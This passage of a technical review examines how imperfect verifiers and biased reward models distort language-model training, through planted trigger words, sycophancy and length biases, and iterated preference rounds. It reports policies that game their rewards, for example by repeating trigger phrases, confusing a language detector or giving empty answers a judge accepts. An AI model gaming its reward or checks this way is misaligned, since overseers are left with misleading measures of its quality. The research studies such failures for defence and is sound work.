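To find out why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues trained another 51 OLMo models, each with a different three-word trigger. For each trigger, they computed a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, according to the true verifier, of the responses that contain the trigger.

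| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers, "Reason step by" and "Let me verify", were about equally bad signs and earned the same reward, but only "Reason step by" destroyed the policy. It was twice as common as "Let me verify" at the start of training, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contains the phrase, instead of answering. "Let me verify" had no effect and disappeared while the policy learned arithmetic.

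The main outcomes were the same with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But an instruction-tuned Qwen model trained normally with the "python" trigger because it never wrote the word.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. When they used it for one step in ten, training was only delayed and no longer reached a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly all responses, so the distortion was almost complete, but quality suffered little because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic.

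### Paying for the trigger only some of the time

In further runs, the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" with a probability of 100%, 80% or 50%. At 100%, accuracy collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run headed towards collapse before beginning to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and its learning curve was nearly normal.

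This looks like a threshold in the size of the offset, while the closed form e^(δ/β) predicts smooth growth from any bonus. The two are easier to reconcile after accounting for the reward the policy gives up by using the trigger. A correct answer always earns 1, while a response that uses the trigger and gets the sum wrong earns an average of 1 at 100%, 0.8 at 80% and 0.5 at 50%. Using the trigger therefore raises the policy's reward only while it would otherwise earn less than that average. At 50%, the advantage ends when the policy gets half of its sums right. At 80%, it lasts much longer, but correct answers still earn more in the end, which would explain the recovery. At 100%, a correct answer never earns more than the trigger.

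The closed form behaves in a similar way. Take a hard prompt to which 5% of the reference policy's responses are wrong but contain the trigger, and 0.1% are correct. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses the trigger in the following share of responses:

| Probability that the trigger pays | Trigger's share under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 70% | 11% |
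| 50% | 0.2% |

The curve is smooth, but three widely spaced points on it would look like a threshold. A smaller β makes it steeper still.

On easy prompts, the closed form doesn't predict a collapse. If 20% of the starting responses are correct, the trigger's share is only 20% even when it is always rewarded, because the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. The measured collapse must therefore depend partly on the path of training. Each sum has its own answer, but writing "python" works on every prompt, so the updates from different prompts reinforce each other.

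More generally, if a feature lowers true reward by c and earns a bonus of δ, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by

e^((δ − c)/β)

The feature becomes more common if δ is larger than c and rarer if δ is smaller. In the standing example c is zero, so there is no threshold. The results for "Certainly" agree with this. A correct answer can easily begin with that word, and as the bonus became less frequent, training improved beyond the plateau without a switch from collapse to near-normal learning.

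In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) instead attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But the definition above uses only the true verifier, so the conditional advantage doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded.

### Why random errors usually do less harm

Random errors do not favour any feature. Suppose that a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, regardless of what else they contain. The average reward is then

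a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The constant a has no effect on training, and the factor 1 − a − b, called J, shrinks all reward differences equally. For the optimal policy, this is equivalent to dividing β by J. If the verifier flips 40% of its verdicts, J is 0.2, so the policy still moves in the right direction but behaves as if the KL penalty were five times larger. The reward stops carrying information only when J reaches zero, at 50% flips.

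In one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B learned competition mathematics while the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When the verifier instead wrongly rewarded responses containing the trigger phrase "reason step by", the policy's accuracy fell to 2%, even though only 12.8% of responses contained the phrase at the start and the verifier therefore made far fewer errors at first. The policy can get more reward by producing the trigger more often, which makes the verifier wrong more often. It can't increase random errors in this way.

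Two further experiments by Egashira and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, they halved the range of a verifier that accepted numbers close to the right answer, so that it accepted errors on only one side. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In the other, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all the correct ones. This only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

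The rule that learnable errors matter more than frequent ones has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi collect several:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.
- Reversing 10% of individual verdicts cost 3.0 to 4.7 points in one study, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups of responses cost less than 2.
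- With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. This fits the formula, since a policy that behaves as if β were larger settles closer to the reference policy. Part of the loss may come from an unusual setup that left out the clipping of updates.
- When researchers replaced the answer key with the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. These errors have a direction, but no single habit earns their reward on every question.

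Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on chance. In another study, a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly because it learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

The good result for Qwen2.5-7B may reflect the choice of model more than the effect of random errors. Completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

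### How planted errors differ from natural offsets

Most planted errors are much larger than the offset in the standing example. The "python" trigger equals the full difference in reward between a wrong answer and a correct one. Wang and colleagues add 0.5 to a rubric score. If those scores run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so the bonus amounts to at least one standard deviation, compared with 0.2 in the standing example. A bonus that large can do real damage, whereas the earlier bound limits the harm from a uniformly small one. The formatting bias studied by Zhang and colleagues seems closer in size to a natural offset, and it produced much distortion but little measurable loss.

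Planted triggers are also unusually clear, since a program can check for a word without error and the word adds the same reward on every prompt. A natural preference for confident or agreeable answers is vaguer and varies between prompts, so it is probably slower to learn. But a keyword adds its reward only once per response, while a length bonus can keep growing as the response gets longer.

Most of these experiments plant one error at a time, but real reward models have many. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with a rule that rejected all English answers, Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely, although the trigger alone had only made it plateau and the language rule alone had only delayed it.

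## Measured biases in existing reward models and their effect on policies

Ordinary reward models get their offsets from the labels. If labellers even slightly prefer responses with some feature, a reward model that predicts their choices well will give responses with that feature higher scores.

### From a lean in the labels to a gap in the scores

Shapira and colleagues work out this conversion for agreement with a user's false belief. It depends on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, take the probability P that a labeller picks the agreeing response and convert it to log-odds. The mixed-pair statistic is the average:

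B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. If labellers pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in half of the mixed pairs and 50% of the time in the other half, the log-odds are 0.41 and 0. B is their average, 0.20, which is the same size as the offset in the standing example.

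Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose labellers pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.02 because the score difference in the tenth pair is −3.9.

As with the planted triggers, the relevant quantity is the offset minus any loss of true quality. A positive B on false beliefs therefore means that the bonus exceeds the value of being right.

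Real reward models also fit their labels imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that if all actual and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, the score gap can fall below B by at most the average prediction error divided by 0.09. In the worst case, an average error of two percentage points could cancel a B of 0.2.

Labellers may favour responses that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, which is how Bai and colleagues collected their data.

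### How often agreement scores higher

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user adds a hint or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?"

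A bonus for agreement is one possible explanation. Even without that bonus, a reward model would score the wrong answer higher about half the time on questions where it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If it scored the right answer higher on 30% of questions and scored at random on the rest, the wrong answer would score higher on 35% of all questions. The two instructions also produced responses in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that an encouraging tone may have raised some scores. They did not control for length. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing with the user is not an error in that case.

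In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, which largely avoids the problem of guessing. They then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, and the models favoured that suggestion on 24% to 63% of these questions. Rates this high are good evidence of a bonus for agreement, although any change to a prompt can reverse some near-ties.

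Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts how best-of-n selection changes agreement. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on responses from a different language model. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. Some success was expected because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select responses, but it was not guaranteed, since a few unusually high scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict. The test also suggests that a gap measured on one model's responses can carry over to another's.

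Agreeing with a false belief makes an answer wrong, so distortion on these prompts directly harms the user. On most prompts, though, the gap was negative and selection made answers more accurate, so the audit doesn't imply that best-of-n with these reward models increases agreement overall.

For policy training, Shapira and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with a version that another project had trained further with PPO. The PPO version agreed with users more often across the full set of prompts. This shows that agreement can increase in a real training run, but it doesn't show that the measured reward gaps caused the increase, because the comparison covered only one pair of models and had no control policy trained on a reward without the gap. The full set also mixes prompts where the theory predicts that agreement will rise with prompts where it predicts that agreement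 will fall.

### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would keep training from increasing agreement. Let M₁ be the average of e^(proxy reward / β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and M₀ the same average over its correcting responses. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. A penalty λ on every agreeing response is an offset of −λ, so it multiplies those odds by e^(−λ/β). The two effects cancel when

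λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

If this value is negative, agreement is already becoming rarer and the penalty is zero. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. Like any fixed offset, the penalty changes only the balance between the two groups.

When the two groups' scores differ only by a fixed bonus, λ equals that bonus. Otherwise, λ depends on β. In the earlier example of a feature with a lower average score but a wider spread, the formula gives a penalty of zero at β = 2, 0.24 at β = 0.5 and 2.0 at β = 0.1. A penalty tuned under light optimisation would therefore be far too weak under strong optimisation.

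Nobody has yet tested this minimal correction in training. In a 2024 experiment cited by Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but this does not show whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training. Using the minimal correction would require reliably detecting both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction would also not remove any sycophancy the reference policy already has.

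### Length

Early RLHF experiments found very large length effects. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for a dialogue dataset and 53% for technical questions.

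They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The judges were language models that may have favoured length, but this can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than the length-only policy (an average of 141 tokens, against 118) and won only 48% of comparisons.

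That reward model was weak by later standards, matching only 61.5% of labels. Developers have since curated preference data to reduce length bias, yet training can still double the length of responses. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. This is one of the models that Fein and colleagues audited, and it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of their audit. Li and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version in which they multiplied each reward by

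1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, a value that worked well in tuning experiments, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The length penalty is a multiplier because subtracting a penalty lets a policy gain reward by being brief, regardless of quality. In tests, subtracted penalties led to short responses with lower task reward.

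| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

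The larger model's extra 1,165 tokens on Arena-Hard brought no measurable improvement, since the policy with rescaled rewards scored at least as well without them. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell below its starting value under ordinary GRPO, so its responses probably got worse as they got longer. Because rescaling counteracts the pressure towards length without removing any bias from the reward model, the experiment does not show how much of the extra length the reward model caused.

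Measurements of the same reward model suggest that a weak bias could have been enough. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt from a small Llama model and found an average correlation of 0.13 between score and length within a prompt, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. But if scores and lengths are normally distributed and β is a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores, the optimal policy's average response is 1.3 standard deviations longer than the reference policy's. Part of this increase is justified, because longer answers are sometimes better. On school mathematics the correlation was only 0.02, so the strength of the length effect depends on the kind of prompt.

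### Biases that a linear edit can and cannot remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove such biases without retraining the reward models. They fed a model pairs of responses with and without a feature and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score. The difference between the average activations with and without the feature gives a direction that represents the feature. They subtracted the part of every response's activations that lay along this direction and computed the score from what remained.

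One test for length bias used mathematics problems, each with an incorrect solution, a correct solution of similar length and a verbose version of the correct one. An unbiased reward model would score the two correct versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

| Reward model | Normal version wins | Verbose version wins | Normal, after edit | Verbose, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
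| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% reflects a bias towards length rather than mathematical ability, since it did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one, which Fein and colleagues attribute to overcorrection in training. The edit nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa and reduced it for the others.

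The edit worked even better on hedging. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the penalty was within 4 points of zero for every model. The edit had mixed results on bias from an answer's position in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

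The edit failed for agreement with users' suggestions. On one set of reasoning tasks, it lowered the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model had originally got wrong, the rate at which correct suggestions led it to the right answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Correct suggestions are useful evidence, which is lost when the edit removes every response to suggestions. On multiple-choice mathematics, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

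Fein and colleagues also describe a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response was under each of ten language models than under the others, and correlated this difference with the reward. The average correlations were weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. However, all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This resembles typicality bias, but the analysis did not hold quality constant, and good text may be more probable under a capable model. Fein and colleagues consider this bias too complex for a simple linear correction.

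The length edit was tested on best-of-n selection but not on policy training. On held-out mathematics problems, it raised best-of-64 accuracy with DeBERTa from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed accuracy with the other four models by at most 0.2 points. This makes sense because only DeBERTa's scores had a sizeable correlation with length on those problems (0.30, against at most 0.03 for the others). On AlpacaEval prompts, after a correction for length, responses selected by the edited model beat those selected by the original slightly more than half the time for four of the five models, but only 46% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

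Such a correction has to work within each prompt, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues also tested an older method that removes a single length trend from the whole dataset. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average correlation within prompts stayed at about 0.1.

### Following an edit through to training

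Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used this kind of edit in training. They changed only the reward model's final layer, which turns activations into a score, and corrected for up to four features at once from a list that included length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, they used the strongest correction that lowered accuracy on held-out preference data by no more than two points.

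Liu and colleagues tested a reward model based on Mistral-7B on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. The original model had a large bias, agreeing with the human choice in 20% of these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The edited model agreed in 56%.

They then used the original and edited rewards to select from the same pools of responses. They also trained one policy with each reward, using GRPO with the same starting point, prompts and KL penalty. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length or style, and separately marked responses as unnecessarily verbose. Each cell gives the result for the original reward, then for the edited one.

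| Policy and method | Quality | Verbose responses | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, best-of-16 | 4.84 / 4.97 | 65% / 55% | 246 / 221 |
| Qwen3-4B, best-of-64 | 4.82 / 4.85 | 64% / 55% | 253 / 220 |
| Qwen3-4B, best-of-256 | 4.96 / 4.97 | 65% / 59% | 265 / 228 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 4.29 / 4.53 | 74% / 58% | 331 / 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-16 | 4.16 / 4.39 | 70% / 57% | 263 / 225 |
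| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-64 | 4.54 / 4.58 | 72% / 57% | 263 / 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-256 | 4.43 / 4.49 | 74% / 62% | 267 / 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 4.02 / 4.01 | 70% / 55% | 318 / 291 |

With the original reward, raising n from 16 to 256 added only 19 words to Qwen's responses and 4 to Llama's, consistent with the slow growth that theory predicts under best-of-n. Training with the original reward lengthened Qwen's responses by 57 words, from 274 to 331, while training with the edited reward added only 11.

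Because only the reward differed between conditions, this is the most direct evidence here that biases in an existing reward model lengthen a policy's responses. For best-of-n, the fixed pools rule out any other cause. The training results are less certain because Liu and colleagues report only one comparison per policy, evaluated on 100 prompts. The reductions in verbosity after training, 16 and 15 percentage points, are a little over two standard errors if the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples. Sycophantic responses also fell from 8% to 4% for Qwen and from 11% to 3% for Llama, but those percentages represent only a few responses.

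There is little evidence that the original bias reduced quality. Ratings were slightly higher with the edited reward in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by less than 0.15 points. The largest gain, 0.24 points for Qwen after training, could easily be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28.

The experiment also doesn't show that a bonus for length alone caused the extra words, because the edit corrected several features together. The edit may have overcorrected, since the method allows corrections up to twice as strong as the one that removes a feature's linear correlation with the score. After training with the edited reward, Llama's responses were 10 words shorter than before training, which could mean that this reward penalised length. If so, the difference between the two rewards overstates the original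 bias. Editing length alone at several strengths, with repeated training runs at each, would settle both questions.

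## Repeated rounds of preference training

When developers repeat preference training, they often use the policy from one round as both the starting point and the reference policy for the next. If the reward model keeps the same offset, each round favours the same feature, and the effects multiply.

### Why the effects multiply

At the optimum, the first round multiplies each response's probability by e^(proxy reward / β), apart from a normalising constant. The second round takes the result as its reference policy and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

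final probability ∝ original probability × e^(k × proxy reward / β)

This is also the optimal policy for a single round with a KL coefficient of β/k. The offset therefore multiplies the feature's odds by e^(kδ/β). In the standing example with β = 0.2, that is a factor of e per round:

| Rounds | Feature's frequency, continuing from the latest policy | Feature's frequency, restarting from the original | KL divergence from the original when continuing |
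|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 13 nats |
| 2 | 45% | 23% | 50 nats |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | about 110 nats |
| 4 | 86% | 23% | 200 nats |

Each round moves the policy only about 13 nats from its own reference, so a developer who tracks that figure sees the same value every time. The distance from the original policy grows with the square of the number of rounds. (As before, these distances assume normally distributed quality.)

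The only policy that matters in the formula is the reference policy in the KL penalty. A run that started from the latest policy but was penalized for diverging from the original one would end at 23% if it converged. Most real runs stop before converging, so their results also depend on the starting weights.

Four rounds with a fixed bonus are equivalent to one round with a smaller β, so the loss of true reward does not multiply in the same way. Average true reward still ends at most δ below that of the original policy. The loss from a per-token bonus has no such limit. In the earlier length example at β = 0.1, the average response grows by 200 tokens in every round, or 800 after four. This is 600 tokens past the point where readers tire of the answer, which lowers true reward by about 3 points.

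### Errors that new labels correct and errors that they repeat

That calculation assumes the reward model stays fixed. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons in every round, and labellers who find the longer answers tiresome will start to prefer shorter ones. Whether new labels stop a feature from growing depends on where the offset comes from.

Part of an offset can come from the labellers' lean, meaning how much they favour the feature beyond its contribution to quality. The rest is the reward model's own error, which arises because it has too little data or scores unfamiliar responses. If training continues from the latest policy,

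change in the feature's log-odds after k rounds = (k × lean + sum of the k errors) / β

With β = 0.2, a systematic reward offset of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55 over four rounds. Errors of the same typical size that vary independently from round to round partly cancel, so they typically multiply or divide the odds by about 7.

New labels also make the reward model's own errors easier to detect as the feature spreads. Only mixed pairs provide direct evidence about the bonus, and they make up 18% of pairs when the feature appears in 10% of responses, 36% when it appears in 23%, and 50% when it appears in 45%. This evidence helps the reward model learn the labellers' lean more precisely, which pushes the bonus towards zero if they have none.

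Correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily undo the distortion. Suppose the second round uses a perfect reward model but continues from the policy that produces the feature 23% of the time. If the feature is harmless, the correct reward doesn't penalize it, so the rate stays at 23%. Restarting from the original policy would return the rate to 10%.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on iterated RLHF. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

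The experiment compared three design choices over four rounds:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Newest, average of all scores, lowest score, or averaged weights | No combination clearly beat the newest model at 70 million parameters |
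| Starting policy | Original supervised model, latest policy, or a mixture of old and new weights | The supervised model was the most robust |

When each round restarted from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores turned negative for first-round policies but stayed positive for fourth-round policies, regardless of how the researchers combined the data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score across all the reward models performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

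Pooling gave the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from only 1,000 in the first. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to clearly beat chance. But more data can't explain all of the improvement, because reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model. Comparisons of the current policy's own responses therefore helped apart from the added data.

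Policies that continued from an overoptimised one overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, with data sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform. The covariance theorem is consistent with this explanation, since even a good reward model can improve a policy only if its responses vary. Mixing the old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

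The recursion predicts growing distortion, but overoptimization shrank in this experiment. The two results are compatible because the gold model both labels the comparisons and defines true quality, so the labellers' bias is zero by construction. The only remaining errors are the reward model's own, which new labels correct. The experiment is good evidence that relabelling repairs a reward model's mistakes, but, as in the single-round experiments, a shift toward the gold model's own bias would count as an improvement.

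Wolf and colleagues also describe an ideal end point, a "performatively stable" reward model, which stays the same when developers optimise against it and retrain it on the results. They note that repeated training need not converge to one, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy greatly. A stable reward model could still be biased. If it had learned the labellers' bias exactly, retraining would not remove that bias, and further policy training would keep increasing how much of the favoured feature appears in the outputs.

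### How fast features drift in practice

Several experiments have tracked features over repeated rounds of DPO. In the formatting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO ran for three rounds and replaced the reference policy in each. After the first round, its policy was already about as biased as the one trained with offline DPO on three times as many pairs. The offline policy can therefore substitute for the round-one policy in a rough test of the recursion.

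| Feature | Start | After about one round | Predicted after three | Measured after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.4% | 4.2% | 84% | 26.9% |
| Lists | 27.0% | 44.8% | 80% | 55.6% |

Both features kept growing, but much more slowly than the recursion predicts. After the first round, the odds of bold text grew about 2.9-fold per round rather than the predicted 11-fold, and the odds of lists grew 1.2-fold rather than 2.2-fold. One likely reason is that prompts differ in how well they suit lists. Once nearly all answers to the suitable prompts contain lists, further growth has to come from prompts where lists are rare. Each round of training may also have stopped well short of the optimum.

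Length can grow faster. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO produced responses nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Their length-corrected win rate was 12%, far below their raw win rate, while a version with a length penalty reached 50.5%. Length corrections are uncertain for answers this long, so the 12% figure may exaggerate the loss of quality, but the gap is large.

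In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found slower drift and little sign of harm to general answer quality. They first trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 10,000 comparisons, then ran four more rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. Every round started from the latest policy and used it as the reference. When an outside reward model chose the preferred responses, the average response length grew from 1,409 characters to 1,418 after one round and 1,709 after four. The length-corrected win rate also rose, from 9.9% to 13.1%.

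Features other than length also changed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o classify responses by traits such as style, tone and depth, and the mix moved further from the initial DPO model's as training went on. On a separate set of human comparisons, the policy's internal rankings also agreed less often with people's choices about honesty and harmlessness. This is a warning sign, though it measures how the model ranks two given responses, not what it writes.

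As a remedy, they estimate the mix of traits in the original preference data and use system prompts to keep later training close to it. With this method, responses averaged 1,187 characters after four rounds, with a length-corrected win rate of 15.2%. The method can stop a bias from accumulating, but it would preserve any bias already in the original mix.

### Selection amplifies traits more reliably than imitation

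Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of restarting in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then ran repeated rounds of DPO. In every comparison, they labeled the latest model's response as better than the original model's, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

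The trait grew stronger across a wide range of settings when each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference, and in some runs it reached an extreme. It mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and growth there stopped after the second round. Restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference policy, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

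Training on a predecessor's outputs without comparisons had a much weaker effect. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and when the models learned from generated documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. This fits the theory, in which preferences between responses repeatedly shift a feature's odds. A model that imitates its predecessor perfectly has the same feature frequencies, so the odds multiplier is 1.

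The amplified traits did not always make the models obviously worse. Coherence scores from GPT-4o-mini often stayed high under continued DPO, although in one run that Roe and colleagues examined closely, sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues assumed a persistent preference, so their experiment shows how training responds to one, not how often real users have one. They also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

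### When the policy supplies its own reward

A policy can also reproduce an offset without any new human judgements. Rearranging the optimal-policy formula gives an implicit reward,

implicit reward = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability)

up to a constant for each prompt. Some developers use it to label new responses. In the standing example at β = 0.2, the first round multiplies the feature's odds by e. The implicit reward then contains a bonus of 0.2 × ln(e) = 0.2, exactly the original offset, and the next round applies it again. If the developer keeps calculating the implicit reward relative to the original policy, the bonus doubles in each later round. The feature's frequency would then go from 10% to 23%, 45%, 86% and 99.7%, provided that training uses the full size of the bonus and not just which response scores higher.

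Length measurements show a similar pattern. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that the responses chosen using its implicit rewards were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. After a length correction, they were 21 characters shorter. Kim and colleagues also ran their four rounds with implicit rewards, and responses reached 2,412 characters, compared with 1,709 with the outside reward model. The implicit-reward run used a β ten times as large, so a lighter penalty can't explain the extra length.

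Mathematics allows a stricter test because researchers can check whether a policy judges its own answers correctly. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies training that samples several answers to each question from the policy and rewards the most common one. If that answer is wrong, training makes the policy give it more often, so it is more likely to be rewarded again in the next round.

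Researchers in one study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems and controlled the rate and direction of the reward errors and how closely they followed the policy's own answers. At the same error rate, errors tied to the policy did substantially more damage than independent ones. Rewarding wrong answers also did more damage than withholding reward from correct ones. When the majority answer was right, however, the same feedback strengthened learning.

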